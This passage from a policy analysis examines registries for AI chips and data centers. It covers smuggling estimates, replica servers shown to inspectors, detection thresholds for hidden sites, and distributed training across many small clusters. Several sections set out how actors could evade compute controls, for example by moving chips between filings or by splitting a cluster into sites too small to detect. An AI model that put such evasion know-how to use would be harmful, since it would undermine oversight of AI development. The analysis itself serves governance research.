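These costs are probably modest compared with the cost of monitoring what the chips do. Baker and colleagues estimate that precise monitoring might require a separate device for every chip, or millions of devices. Belfield argues that random audits would probably be enough to check the registries, so checking them can be cheaper.

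The most obvious way for a regulator to save money is to have Northfield fill in a single form for both registries. That would spare the company some work, but it would also do the most damage, because both records would then repeat Northfield's own account. To get an independent record, the regulator would have to collect purchase data from Northfield's suppliers, which means more reporting for them.

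## Chips that move, sit in storage or are replaced by dummies

A site registry and a chip registry should match as long as every chip is running at its declared address. If someone moves a chip, leaves it in a crate or replaces it with a replica, the registries may no longer match, or they may match and both be wrong. In a March 2026 case, American prosecutors alleged that smugglers filled a warehouse with replicas to hide that the real servers had gone to China.

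### Movement between two filings

Foreign data centers that BIS has approved in advance report to it twice a year. Suppose one in Malaysia reports on June 30 and December 31 and has 5,000 H100s set up for ping-based location verification. Between reports, its operator secretly sends 2,000 of the chips to a country where they are forbidden.

| Date | Event | Site registry | Chip registry | Daily pings |
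|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 30 | The operator files | 5,000 chips | 5,000 chips at the site | 5,000 replies |
| July 10 | 2,000 chips leave | 5,000 chips | 5,000, unless someone reports the transfer | 3,000 replies |
| July 25 | The 2,000 chips start work abroad | 5,000 chips | 5,000, unless someone reports the transfer | 3,000 replies, plus up to 2,000 that arrive too slowly |
| December 31 | The operator files again | 3,000 chips if the filing is honest | 3,000 if the filing is honest | 3,000 replies |

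The site registry is wrong for 174 days even if the operator files truthfully in December, and if the operator lies, it stays wrong until someone visits. BIS could ask for the site's inventory log in September, but that only helps if the operator recorded the chips' departure.

The chips could also return before the next filing. If they ran abroad from July 25 to December 20 and then came back, both filings would be accurate. At the 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second assumed for the Ohio site, 2,000 H100s could perform about 10²⁵ operations in those 148 days, ten times the draft superintelligence treaty's limit for a training run. The treaty's 90-day reporting interval would make such a round trip harder to complete between filings, but not impossible.

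With a daily ping, the overseer would notice within a day of the chips' departure that 2,000 of them had stopped replying. If they later replied from another country, the longer delay could also show that they had moved. But a smuggler has no reason to let them reply, so the overseer would probably never get that evidence.

Avellar and Grunewald point out that pings can't detect diversion before a chip is first installed. This is a serious weakness, because the largest alleged smuggling scheme diverted servers before their supposed buyer had used them. A chip registry could narrow the gap by requiring the buyer to explain where a chip is if it hasn't replied to a ping within, say, 90 days of export.

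Until then, most of the evidence comes from border checks. Malaysian customs officers seized 72 servers with AI chips at Kuala Lumpur's airport in June 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysian Customs seizes AI chips worth $16.7m at Kuala Lumpur airport* (2026). Someone had declared them as "computer components" and planned to send them elsewhere in Asia, which requires a permit. Fortune's *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips* (2026) describes a similar false declaration in October. In both cases the officers could not rely on the customs declaration, and a chip registry would have contained the same false information if the sender had filled in both.

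Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025) quotes a Reuters report that American investigators secretly put location trackers in shipments they considered high-risk. A tracker has its own battery, so it works while the chips have no power. But it shows where the package is, not which chips are inside, and nobody could track every shipment this way for the life of the chips.

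Customs statistics can reveal movement on a larger scale. Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Smuggling could explain the $3.2 billion difference, since a smuggler has more reason to mislead Malaysian officials than Chinese ones. But two customs services can classify or value the same goods differently, and not every server contains AI chips, so the difference doesn't prove smuggling. The statistics also don't identify individual chips or buyers.

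### Estimates of smuggling into China

The best current estimate, from Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), is that chips equivalent to 660,000 H100s had been smuggled into China by the end of 2025, with a 90 percent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The middle figure is about 3 percent of the world's AI computing power and a third of China's. It would fill 132 of the 5,000-chip clusters that Scher and Thiergart worry about.

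Epoch AI combined two separate estimates of chip smuggling. The diversion estimate starts from chips that allegedly left the legal supply chain, and the resale estimate starts from sellers of smuggled chips in China. Smugglers have to both divert chips and resell them, so the two totals should roughly match.

| | Diversion estimate | Resale estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | Indictments and news investigations, covering about 282,000 H100-equivalents | News reports on the number of sellers and the size of their deals |
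| Main unknowns | How much smuggling nobody has detected, and how many allegations are true | Number of sellers (20 to 200 in 2025) and how many chips each one sells |
| Median | 530,000 | 700,000 |
| 90 percent range | 180,000 to 1.6 million | 230,000 to 2.3 million |

The detection rate matters most for the diversion estimate:

total smuggled = smuggling in known cases ÷ share of smuggling detected

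Suppose that 150,000 H100-equivalents in the known cases reached China. The total would be 1.5 million if investigators and journalists have detected 10 percent of all smuggling, 600,000 if they have detected 25 percent, and about 190,000 if they have detected 80 percent. Epoch AI uses a median of 25 percent, partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud. The analogy is reasonable, but nobody has measured the detection rate for chip smuggling.

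There are also few known cases. Two of them, one involving the server maker Super Micro and the other the Singaporean cloud company Megaspeed, account for almost 90% of the computing power in Epoch AI's list, and the allegations in both cases are unproven.

According to reporting cited by Epoch AI, the company Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips by November 2025, but Nvidia found equipment equivalent to only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The missing 50,000 might be in China, but some could have been in storage or on their way to a data center, so Epoch AI's model allows for anywhere from none to all of them having been diverted.

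Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, admitted in testimony that some of the company's chips had ended up in China (Gioino, 2026, *‘Troubling and potentially telling’*). He could not or would not tell senators how many, writes McGuire (2026) in *After Jensen Huang’s Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* McGuire wants investigators to work out exactly how many chips went to which data centers. A comprehensive chip registry and a site registry would have made that count much easier.

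An earlier estimate covers 2024 alone. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), gives a median of about 140,000 chips smuggled to China and a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. Its model simulates two routes. In one, shell companies buy small numbers of chips from resellers. In the other, real cloud companies act as fronts, buying large numbers directly from server makers or chip companies and sending some of them to China.

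CNAS also searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for controlled chips. The sellers' claimed stock implied a total of about 100,000 H100s, though CNAS considers this data patchy and probably unreliable. A seller can list chips before obtaining them, and several sellers can list the same ones.

Epoch AI's median estimate for 2024 is 169,000 smuggled chips, not far from CNAS's. The two estimates are only partly independent, because Epoch AI based parts of its resale model on CNAS's work, including the range for the number of sellers in 2024. There is strong evidence that smugglers have moved well over 100,000 chips, but not enough to tell whether the total is closer to 300,000 or 1.5 million.

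### Chips with no power

A chip must run a program to sign a reply and needs a network connection to send it. A chip in a crate can do neither, so a landmark server gets no reply whether the crate is in an approved warehouse or a forbidden country.

A registry designed for data centers would also miss the warehouse. No computing equipment is running there, so a threshold based on power doesn't apply. Satellite images would show an ordinary industrial building without large cooling equipment, and its electricity bill would cover little more than lights and forklifts.

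The largest reported example is in Hong Kong, where about 600,000 Nvidia H200s were in storage in early November 2026, according to two unnamed people quoted in AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026), a Reuters story. An H200 has more memory than an H100 but the same rated 8-bit speed, so the stock equals about 600,000 H100-equivalents. That is nearly as much as Epoch AI's median estimate for all smuggling into China through 2025. Running the chips would take 720 megawatts at the 1.2 kilowatts per chip in Scher and Thiergart's example.

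This stock isn't evidence of smuggling, because Washington had permitted Nvidia to sell H200s to approved Chinese buyers. In *China's AI Chip Deficit*, McGuire dates that change to an announcement on December 8, 2025. By May 2026 Washington had cleared ten companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance. The chips were waiting because Beijing, which wants to rely less on American technology, had not approved large-scale imports. It had let some in, and one source said several large internet companies had each received about 10,000.

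Chips in storage could be diverted. Three people told Reuters that small quantities had reached mainland China through intermediaries and indirect routes. The incentive is strong, because by the end of October sellers on the mainland were asking more than 6 million yuan for a server with eight H200s, about three times the price a year earlier. Knowing how many chips were still in storage would help an American regulator judge whether they were going only to approved buyers.

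The stock seems to have grown quickly. On July 14, the head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler, told Congress that there had been "minimal exports of any H200s to China so far", as quoted in AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals* (Quaggin, 2026) shows that his statement covered Hong Kong as well as the mainland. If Kessler and Reuters' sources were both right, an average of about 5,000 chips a day arrived over the next 115 days. A chip registry that recorded storage could confirm this, which public information can't.

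### What would reveal a stockpile

Several kinds of evidence could reveal stored chips, and none requires the chips to reply while crated.

| Evidence | What it could show | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Sales and license records | Number of chips sold and the approved buyer | The warehouse, and any later transfer that nobody reports |
| Customs records | Declared arrivals and departures | Chips that leave undeclared or under a false description |
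| Declarations of storage | Address, holder and serial numbers | Warehouses that nobody declares |
| Requests to return a chip | Whether the holder can produce a particular chip | Every chip that nobody asks for |

Sales records are the best place to start in Hong Kong. Advanced AI chips need an American license to go there, so the US government should already know how many each buyer is allowed to receive. Comparing sales records with the number of installed chips would reveal any large gap, but it can't show whether the uninstalled chips are still in a warehouse.

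Customs records could narrow this down. Suppose 650,000 H200s had entered Hong Kong and 50,000 had left for the mainland with approval, so 600,000 should remain. If smugglers had taken out another 20,000 without declaring them, the calculation would still give 600,000, but the warehouses would contain 580,000. An official would have to count the crates to notice the missing chips, which would be enough for four hidden clusters of 5,000.

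If companies had to declare where they store chips, officials would know where to count them. CNAS argues that BIS could use its existing powers to require notice of every export, re-export and change of ownership of controlled chips. The government would then have a record of each chip's current holder, and it could add a field for the warehouse's address. Avellar and Grunewald also suggest comparing license applications with carriers' tracking data and the reports that warehouses write when goods arrive. These records come from several companies, so a smuggler would have to falsify more than one.

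Under the draft superintelligence treaty's 16-H100 limit, a warehouse of crated chips would need monitoring even if nobody planned to switch them on. A narrower rule would probably be enough for export controls. BIS could require companies to declare stored chips as a condition of the license, but only above a certain number, so a company with a few spare servers would be exempt.

Avellar and Grunewald propose another check that works on unpowered chips. BIS would pick serial numbers at random from a chip registry and give the holders 24 to 48 hours to send those chips to a nearby American embassy, consulate or commercial office. Late or missing chips would lead to an investigation. They rate this method highly effective, but CSET found that mail-in inspections in general are not secure enough, partly because a holder could send a replica with the right serial number. A replica would fail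 if officials also powered it up and requested a signed reply.

This idea would work less well in Hong Kong, which borders Shenzhen on the mainland, because a chip could easily travel from Shenzhen to Hong Kong within 48 hours. Pings would have a similar problem once the chips were running, because they are accurate to 20 miles at best, which may not be enough to show which side of the border a chip is on. An unannounced inspection of the declared warehouse could reveal more than either remote method, if Hong Kong's government allowed it.

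### Replicas with real serial numbers

The indictment against three men linked to Super Micro shows why counting crates may not be enough. The Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* summarizes the charges, which are allegations, and the men are presumed innocent. The release doesn't name the company, but Fortune (2026) identifies it as Super Micro. One defendant was a co-founder and senior executive, another was a manager in Taiwan, and the third was an outside broker. According to Fox News, Super Micro said it was not a defendant, had placed the two employees on leave and had cut ties with the broker.

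Prosecutors allege that the men arranged for a company in Southeast Asia, "Company-1" in the indictment, to order servers in its own name. The company bought about $2.5 billion worth in 2024 and 2025. A logistics company then allegedly repacked servers in unmarked boxes and shipped them to China, including at least $510 million worth between late April and mid-May 2025.

According to the Department of Justice, when Super Micro's compliance staff wanted to see the servers Company-1 had bought, the defendants showed them thousands of non-working replicas at Company-1's supposed storage sites. Some were in a rented warehouse that Super Micro audited in August 2025. Prosecutors say the broker and another man later prepared some of the same replicas for a Commerce Department inspection by putting serial-number stickers on them and on their boxes. A surveillance camera recorded the two men doing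 this.

Gregory Allen, a policy analyst, had warned Congress in 2025 about this kind of deception. He cited a December 2024 press investigation, which found that smugglers had copied the serial numbers of Super Micro servers already in China and attached them to other servers before inspections.

A registry of serial numbers would not have exposed the alleged trick. It would have listed Company-1 as the holder, a storage declaration would have given the warehouse's address, and an inspector would have found the right number of boxes with the right stickers. All three would have matched because the people accused of moving the servers also controlled what the inspector saw.

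Attestation would have exposed the replicas. If an inspector had switched on a server and requested a signed reply, a replica without working chips couldn't have produced one, and a replica containing a different chip would have produced the wrong signature. Testing one server is enough if every server in the warehouse is a replica. Avellar and Grunewald recommend checking serial numbers first, which is quick, and then confirming the result by attestation of a powered-on chip. The inspector should also connect to the server directly and keep it off the building's network, so that the reply can't come from a machine somewhere else.

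This would have been practical for many of the servers in the case. Epoch AI assumes that about half the chips were B200s, which are from the Blackwell generation supported by Nvidia's signed checks. A warehouse may not have the power supply for a large AI server, so the inspector might have to bring equipment or take a few servers to a data center. That would cost little compared with $2.5 billion of purchases. Checking whether the machines worked would also have exposed these replicas, though it wouldn't have shown which chips a working machine contained.

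Site records could have raised suspicion before anyone visited. Epoch AI quotes the indictment's claim that Company-1 didn't have the capacity to store or use so many servers. By Epoch AI's estimate, $2.5 billion would have bought about 141,000 H100-equivalents. If they used as much power per H100-equivalent as Colossus 2 and New Carlisle do, running them would have taken 121 to 179 megawatts. If Company-1 had no data center of roughly that size, and none under construction, a regulator with a site registry could have asked why it kept buying. Company-1 could have answered that the servers were in storage, but that answer would have become harder to believe with each new order.

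### What a missing reply proves

A missing reply doesn't prove that a chip was diverted, because chips also stop replying when they are faulty, under repair or in storage. The Hong Kong stockpile alone would produce 600,000 missing replies, even if no one had broken any rules.

The pattern of missing replies can rule out some of these explanations. A data center with 5,000 chips would replace only about two a month at the American supercomputing center's replacement rate. If 2,000 of its chips stopped replying on the same night and didn't reply for weeks, individual breakdowns couldn't explain it. A power cut or network fault could, but the operator should be able to show that one happened.

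The electricity meter would help separate these cases. The 2,000 H100s in the Malaysian example would use about 2.4 megawatts at full load. If the site's consumption fell by that amount when the replies stopped, someone had probably removed the chips or switched them off. If consumption didn't change, a network fault would be more likely, although the operator could also have connected other equipment. The meter can't show whether a chip is in the building's storeroom or in another country.

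The holder is in the best position to settle that. Under a workable rule, the overseer would allow a short period for repairs and ask for an explanation after, say, two weeks. If the holder said the chips were in storage, an inspector could choose a few and have them switched on. A holder who couldn't produce them would have to account for them, as under a last-holder rule. The overseer would need the central record of intended locations that CSET recommends, because without it the overseer might not know whom to ask.

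## Clusters split up or rebuilt elsewhere

Anyone who diverts chips to train a model eventually has to plug them in. The building then uses electricity and gives off heat, so overseers have some chance of finding it even if the chips never respond to a ping. Larger sites are easier to find, so the sites that matter most are the ones large enough to break a rule but too small for overseers to notice.

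### How small a site can be and still matter

The answer depends on the rule. Of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared, four would ban training runs above a fixed number of operations. The draft superintelligence treaty sets its limit at 10²⁴, Al Ramiah and colleagues set theirs at 10²⁵, and the other two proposals use 10²⁷. A cluster reaches a limit after:

time = limit ÷ (number of chips × useful operations per chip per second)

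The table uses 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second for each H100, as in the Ohio example.

| Cluster | Time to 10²⁴ | Time to 10²⁵ | Time to 10²⁷ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 H100s | 289 days | 8 years | 790 years |
| 1,000 H100s | 29 days | 289 days | 79 years |
| 5,000 H100s | 6 days | 58 days | 16 years |
| 100,000 H100s | 7 hours | 3 days | 289 days |

Under the strictest limit, a cheater wouldn't need to combine hidden sites, because 5,000 H100s could finish a forbidden training run in under a week. Under the loosest limit, the same cluster would need 16 years, so it would matter only as part of a larger group. How well distributed training works therefore matters a great deal under the looser limits and hardly at all under the strictest one.

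### How small a site can be and still be found

Koopmanschap and Barten put the limit of reliable detection at about 10 megawatts, or roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents, for a site that nobody is trying to hide. They base this mainly on cooling equipment, which satellites can see, and on electricity use, which utilities can measure.

A 10-megawatt site sheds its heat through tall arrays of cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers, which are economical only above 5 to 10 megawatts. The facility fits in about 2,000 square meters, which is small for a building with so much cooling. In the United States, 43 percent of commercial buildings larger than 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower, compared with 3 percent of smaller ones.

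| Site size | Power | Cooling equipment outside | What else looks similar |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 H100-equivalents | 10 megawatts | Arrays of cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | Few buildings of the same size, but many factories and cryptocurrency mines use as much power |
| 1,000 H100-equivalents | 1 megawatt | Air-cooled chillers on the roof or the ground | Hospitals, hotels, supermarkets, cold-storage warehouses |
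| 100 H100-equivalents | 0.1 megawatts | Ordinary air-conditioning units beside a 12-meter container | A large share of commercial buildings |

The change between the first two rows is less sharp than it looks. Only 3 percent of American commercial buildings have central chillers, so a 1-megawatt site would still be somewhat unusual. But those buildings contain 19 percent of commercial floor space, and an analyst who investigated all of them would mostly find hospitals and offices.

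A data center's electricity demand is distinctive for its steadiness as well as its size. It stays nearly flat, while most commercial buildings use much less electricity at night. A utility would notice a 10-megawatt load like this but couldn't tell that it came from AI chips. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centers above that size worldwide, which is probably an undercount. The United States also has at least 137 cryptocurrency mining sites, some of them far larger than 10 megawatts.

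The direct evidence for the 10-megawatt figure comes from a program Joshua Clymer built in 2025 to recognize data centers in satellite images. It found every data center above 10 megawatts in its test sample but missed all four below that size (3.2, 1.2, 0.5 and 0.5 megawatts).

Four sites are too few to establish a limit. A program that could find half of all small data centers would still miss four in a row one time in 16. The sample also had no sites between 3.2 and 10 megawatts, so how well the program would work at 7 megawatts, for example, is unknown. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their figure is based on this single analysis and that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites.

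A useful search also has to produce few false alarms. Suppose a program examined a million commercial buildings and wrongly flagged one in 1,000. Inspectors would have to rule out 1,000 buildings, even if the program found every real data center.

Larger sites can go undetected if they are deliberately hidden. Koopmanschap and Barten think overseers couldn't rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although the largest of these would be difficult to conceal. Drones can photograph a building from the side in much finer detail than a satellite can, but a government can close its airspace to them. Seismic sensors can pick up the vibration of cooling equipment underground, but someone has to place them near the site, so they are better for confirming a suspicion than for searching a country.

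### What a public search has found

Epoch AI's catalog shows how much outsiders can find without secret sources. The catalog opened in November 2025 with 13 American sites, and Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* put its coverage at about 15 percent of the world's AI computing power. Koopmanschap and Barten still use that outdated figure. The catalog now has 99 sites, and Epoch AI's *Methodology* estimates that it covered 46 percent on December 3, 2026, with a 90 percent range of 30 to 79 percent.

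The other 54 percent is not necessarily hard to find, since Epoch AI prioritizes the largest sites, concentrates on the United States, and mostly leaves out data centers that opened before 2024. But progress has slowed. The 13 sites added since September raised coverage only from 44 percent to about 46 percent, while the world's total kept growing.

The sites in the catalog are also much larger than those a cheater would build. Epoch AI puts their total capacity for computing equipment at 15.7 gigawatts, an average of about 159 megawatts each. The biggest is Colossus 2, which Epoch AI now puts at 1,246 megawatts and 1.475 million H100-equivalents, up from 946 megawatts and 1.1 million. Epoch AI warns that the many sites below 100 megawatts could add up to a significant amount of computing power.

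Most searches for data centers begin with a lead, such as a company announcement, a news story or a social media post. For example, Epoch AI's analysts read that Amazon had data centers in Madison County, Mississippi. They found newly cleared land in satellite images of the county and recognized the buildings by comparing them with an Amazon site in Indiana. Epoch AI looks for cooling equipment, rows of backup generators and an electrical substation together. A secret site would offer fewer leads, and its owner would have no reason to reuse a recognizable design.

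Even a large site can lack visible cooling, the most useful of these features. Amazon's standard data center has no obvious cooling fans outside, yet Epoch AI says it can house tens of thousands of Amazon's Trainium AI chips. That many chips would probably need more than 10 megawatts, so visible cooling isn't a reliable test even above Koopmanschap and Barten's limit. Epoch AI expects this design to become less practical as chips use more power in the same space.

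### Twenty sites of 5,000 chips

Each of the 20 hidden sites in Scher and Thiergart's example would draw about 6 megawatts, which falls in the gap in Clymer's sample. That is also near the bottom of the range in which cooling towers make economic sense, so a site's owner could plausibly choose less conspicuous cooling equipment.

Splitting the cluster makes each site harder to find, but it also gives overseers 20 chances to find one. If they have the same independent chance q of finding each site, then:

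chance of finding at least one = 1 − (1 − q)²⁰

| Chance of finding any given site | Chance of finding at least one of 20 |
|---|---|
| 1% | 18% |
| 5% | 64% |
| 10% | 88% |
| 20% | 99% |

Suppose overseers would have a 95 percent chance of finding a single building that held all 100,000 chips. Splitting the chips up would help the cheater only if the chance of finding each small site was below about 14 percent. Clymer's four small sites are too few to show whether it is, because a program with a 14 percent chance of finding each one would miss all four more than half the time.

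The calculation probably overstates the overseers' odds, because the sites' chances of being detected aren't independent. If a state found one design that analysts couldn't recognize in satellite images, it could use that design for all 20 sites. On the other hand, 20 sites need more builders, electricians and guards than one, and any of them might talk. Finding one site could also lead investigators to the rest through shared contractors or network connections.

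A state might not have to build anything, since Scher and Thiergart point out that many existing data centers already have enough power for a cluster of this size. If a government moved 5,000 AI chips into one of its ordinary data centers, a satellite image would still show an ordinary data center. A registry limited to AI data centers would not list the building. A broader registry would, but someone would have to go inside to discover that the chips had changed.

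Scher and Thiergart also consider it difficult but feasible for a determined state to supply hundreds of megawatts of power in secret. The US Navy alone has at least 100 nuclear reactors, each with an electrical output of tens to low hundreds of megawatts.

### Training one model at many sites

The 20 sites would be useful for a very large training run only if they could train the same model together. In the standard approach, called data parallelism, each group of chips holds a copy of the model and trains it on different data. The groups combine their results after every step, which requires very fast connections.

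Google's DiLoCo method, short for "distributed low-communication", reduces the traffic. It has three stages:

1. Each group starts with the same model and trains its own copy for a set number of steps.
2. Each group reports how far its copy's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, have moved from the shared version.
3. A central program combines these changes, updates the shared version and sends it back.

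In the simplest form, the combined change for M groups is:

average change = (1 ÷ M) × sum over all groups of (shared parameters − the group's parameters)

*Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush, Donchev and colleagues, 2026) describes the newest version, which divides the model into 24 pieces and synchronizes one at each step. This keeps traffic steady. The groups also keep training while the data travels, and the central program doesn't wait for slow or broken groups.

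The researchers simulated the bandwidth needed to train a model with 5 billion parameters at eight data centers while keeping the chips busy 95 percent of the time.

| Method | Bandwidth if a step takes 1 second | Bandwidth if a step takes 5 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Standard data parallelism | 198 gigabits per second | 40 gigabits per second |
| Decoupled DiLoCo | 3.3 gigabits per second | 0.68 gigabits per second |
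| Decoupled DiLoCo with compressed updates | 0.84 gigabits per second | 0.17 gigabits per second |

Google also tried the method over real distances. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard et al. 2026) reports that the team trained a model with 12 billion parameters in four regions of the United States, using connections of 2 to 5 gigabits per second. Training ran more than 20 times faster than with standard synchronization, but that ratio exaggerates the advantage because the standard method ran without the extra bandwidth that a company would normally arrange. A more informative comparison is with Decoupled DiLoCo in a single data center, which ran at about the same speed as when its eight groups were spread across the country.

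The distributed models were also about as good as those trained the standard way. With 9 billion parameters and eight groups, the distributed model averaged 68.0 percent on text benchmarks and 55.3 percent on image benchmarks, compared with 67.8 and 56.2 percent for standard training. In a test with 2 billion parameters, going from eight groups to 16 lowered the average image score from 37.6 to 33.6 percent but hardly changed the text score. The researchers think that larger models and more training data could reduce this loss. They didn't test 20 groups, the number in Scher and Thiergart's example, but a state could use fewer groups by linking neighboring sites with fast cables.

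These runs were tiny by current standards. One of the larger runs trained a 5-billion-parameter model on a trillion tokens, the fragments of text and images that a model processes. That took about 3 × 10²² operations, by the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token, or a thirtieth of the draft treaty's limit. Scher and Thiergart's 100,000 H100s could do the same training in about 13 minutes.

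Evidence from much larger runs comes from companies with excellent networks. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) reports that OpenAI trained GPT-4.5, and Google trained Gemini 1.5, in more than one data center, though neither company has published the distances. Google also trained the earlier Gemini Ultra by combining blocks of 4,096 chips in several data centers. Each block was close to the size of one of the hypothetical hidden clusters, and Scher and Thiergart cite an outside estimate that Google used 12 to 19 of them. Those chips were slower than H100s, and Google could connect them without having to hide anything.

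Companies are building even faster connections. *Multicluster training* quotes Microsoft executive Scott Guthrie as saying that the company's network between AI data centers supports up to 400 terabits per second. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* concludes that a 10-gigawatt training run across 23 sites would be technically feasible with a 4,800-kilometer fiber network. The number of sites is similar to Scher and Thiergart's, but each site would be about 70 times larger.

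A hidden run would need to match the scale of these projects using connections as modest as those in Google's tests, which no published experiment has done. Bandwidth probably wouldn't prevent it, but the effect on model quality is harder to predict. If the required bandwidth grew in proportion to model size, a trillion-parameter model with five-second steps would need about 34 gigabits per second with compressed updates. That is more than Google used in its real test but less than a ten-thousandth of what Microsoft says its network can carry.

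Scher and Thiergart's hypothetical cost penalty of 30 percent therefore looks reasonable, and perhaps too high, for the sizes that Google tested, but it is still a guess for a frontier model. If the state made up for the loss with more chips, it would need 26 sites instead of 20. If overseers had a 5 percent chance of finding each site, their chance of finding at least one would rise from 64 to 74 percent.

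Finding one site would prove that someone was cheating, but it might not stop the run. Google designed its method to continue when chips fail, and it would also continue if inspectors closed a building. Douillard and colleagues simulated 1.2 million chips, each failing about once a year. With the chips split into eight groups, 88 percent of the available computing time went to useful training, compared with 58 percent for standard training that could drop failed chips and carry on. Closing one of 20 equal sites would remove 5 percent of the computing power, so overseers would have to find most of the others to stop the model from being completed.

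Splitting a training run across sites also creates evidence that a single cluster wouldn't. Koopmanschap and Barten note that a training run's distinctive traffic normally stays inside the building. With 20 sites, some of it has to travel between them for weeks or months. Encryption would hide the contents of this traffic but not its steady volume. A state that owned the cables could hide the volume from outsiders too, so this evidence is likely to be more useful against a company than against a state.

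Researchers disagree about how far distributed training will go. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* warns that if it continues to scale, frontier training runs could become physically undetectable within a decade, but says it is unclear whether such methods can keep up with the frontier. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale* finds that training over the ordinary internet is growing about 20-fold a year and is technically feasible at frontier scale, but says the developers using this approach are unlikely to gather enough computing power this decade. Their main obstacle is a shortage of chips, which a state that had already diverted 100,000 H100s wouldn't face.

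### When a declared cluster moves

A cluster can also be removed from a declared site and rebuilt elsewhere. Suppose Northfield removes all 20,000 H100s from its Ohio data center and someone reinstalls them in four other buildings, with 5,000 in each.

| Situation | Site registry | Chip registry | Pings, if the chips support them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone reports the move | Ohio's count falls and four new entries appear | 20,000 changes of address | Replies stop, then resume from the new sites |
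| Nobody declares the new buildings | Ohio's count falls at the next honest filing | The chips are still listed in Ohio, or under whatever false status Northfield reports | Replies stop and resume only if the new operator allows it |
| The chips have no registry entries | Ohio's count falls at the next honest filing | Nothing | Nothing |

In the second situation, the site registry shows that Northfield's computing power in Ohio has fallen, but not whether the chips were sold, scrapped or moved. Data centers close and replace equipment for ordinary reasons, so the fall isn't suspicious in itself. The chip registry gives investigators 20,000 serial numbers to look for. If Northfield reported H100-000482 as scrapped and an inspector later found it running in another building, the serial number would show that the report was false and connect the new cluster to the old one.

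Serial numbers also keep an overseer from mistaking a rebuilt cluster for new computing power. If the overseer had only site records, 20,000 H100s might appear in the new owner's declaration months before Northfield removed them from its own. The overseer would count them twice until Northfield filed again. Matching serial numbers would show that both declarations listed the same chips.

If the four new buildings were in the same metropolitan area as the Ohio site, pings might be too imprecise to tell the locations apart. An overseer would notice only that the chips stopped replying for a few days and then resumed, much as they might during major repairs.

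A complete move would show clearly on the electricity meter, since the H100s draw about 24 megawatts at full load. A partial move could be much harder to detect. Epoch AI says that large AI data centers typically use 60 to 80 percent of their capacity on average, because of idle time and maintenance. At 70 percent, the 50-megawatt Ohio site would average 35 megawatts. If 5,000 H100s left, enough for one of Scher and Thiergart's hidden clusters, the remaining equipment could draw at most 44 megawatts. The site would still average 35 megawatts if the remaining chips were busy 80 percent of the time.

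Satellite images wouldn't reveal the difference either, because the building, the generators and the cooling equipment would all still be there. Epoch AI sometimes uses thermal images from drones to check whether a site is operating, but these would show that the Ohio site still was. An inspector could discover the loss by counting the chips, or an overseer could notice that 5,000 of them had stopped responding to pings.

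If the chips never had registry entries, the site declaration may be the only official record that they existed. A fall in the declared count from 20,000 to 15,000 would at least give a regulator a reason to ask Northfield for sales or scrapping records. Without serial numbers, Northfield could point to 5,000 other H100s and say they were the missing ones. If the chips had never been at a declared site either, neither registry would show anything. Overseers would have to rely on satellites, power data, informants and sales records, with perhaps a million chips still unaccounted for worldwide.

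Chip tracking has a clear advantage as hidden sites get smaller. Koopmanschap and Barten argue that it doesn't stop working below a particular cluster size, because each chip has its own record wherever it is. But small losses are still easier to miss. An audit of one chip in 1,000 would almost certainly catch the loss of 5,000 chips but would usually miss the loss of 100. A cluster of 100 H100s could exceed the draft treaty's training limit in less than ten months.

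## Changes of owner, tenant and user

A different company could take control of all the chips at the fictional Ohio site without moving them. The chips would still respond to pings from the same place, so a location check would not detect the change. Whether an overseer learned of it would depend on which parties the registries list and who has to update the entries.

### Five roles

Up to five parties have some control over the chips in a data center. The table uses press reports about Megaspeed, the Singaporean cloud company that imported more Nvidia chips than Nvidia found at the company's sites.

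| Role | What this party can do | Megaspeed's sites in Southeast Asia |
|---|---|---|
| Owner of the building | End a lease or close the building | Bain Capital's data center unit |
| Tenant | Install equipment in leased space | Megaspeed, until the building's owner removed it |
| Owner of the chips | Sell the chips or take them away | Megaspeed |
| Operator | Run the servers and decide who gets access | Speedmatrix, a Megaspeed subsidiary |
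| Remote user | Decide what the chips compute, over the internet | Alibaba |

*Bain Capital's data center unit removes disgraced tenant* (Tom's Hardware) identifies the landlord and the operator. *MegaSpeed* (Nanos, Nishball and Patel) names Alibaba as the primary customer. These parties may not all have been involved in the same building.

One company can also be both the user of chips and a part-owner of the company that rents them out. According to The Information, Nvidia is paying Lambda, a cloud company it partly owns, a total of $1.5 billion to rent Nvidia chips.

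The most important role depends on the rule. A limit on training runs concerns whoever decides what the chips compute, usually the remote user, while a last-holder rule concerns whoever could sell the chips or take them away.

### What each record would show

Suppose five events happen at the Ohio site, where Northfield Compute owns and operates 30,000 chips. The registries have the same fields as the specimen entries, and everyone reports what those fields require.

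| Event | Site registry | Chip registry | Ping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Northfield's shareholders sell the company | No change | No change | No change |
| Northfield sells 5,000 chips to a fund and leases them back | Same count, with a second chip owner | 5,000 transfers | No change |
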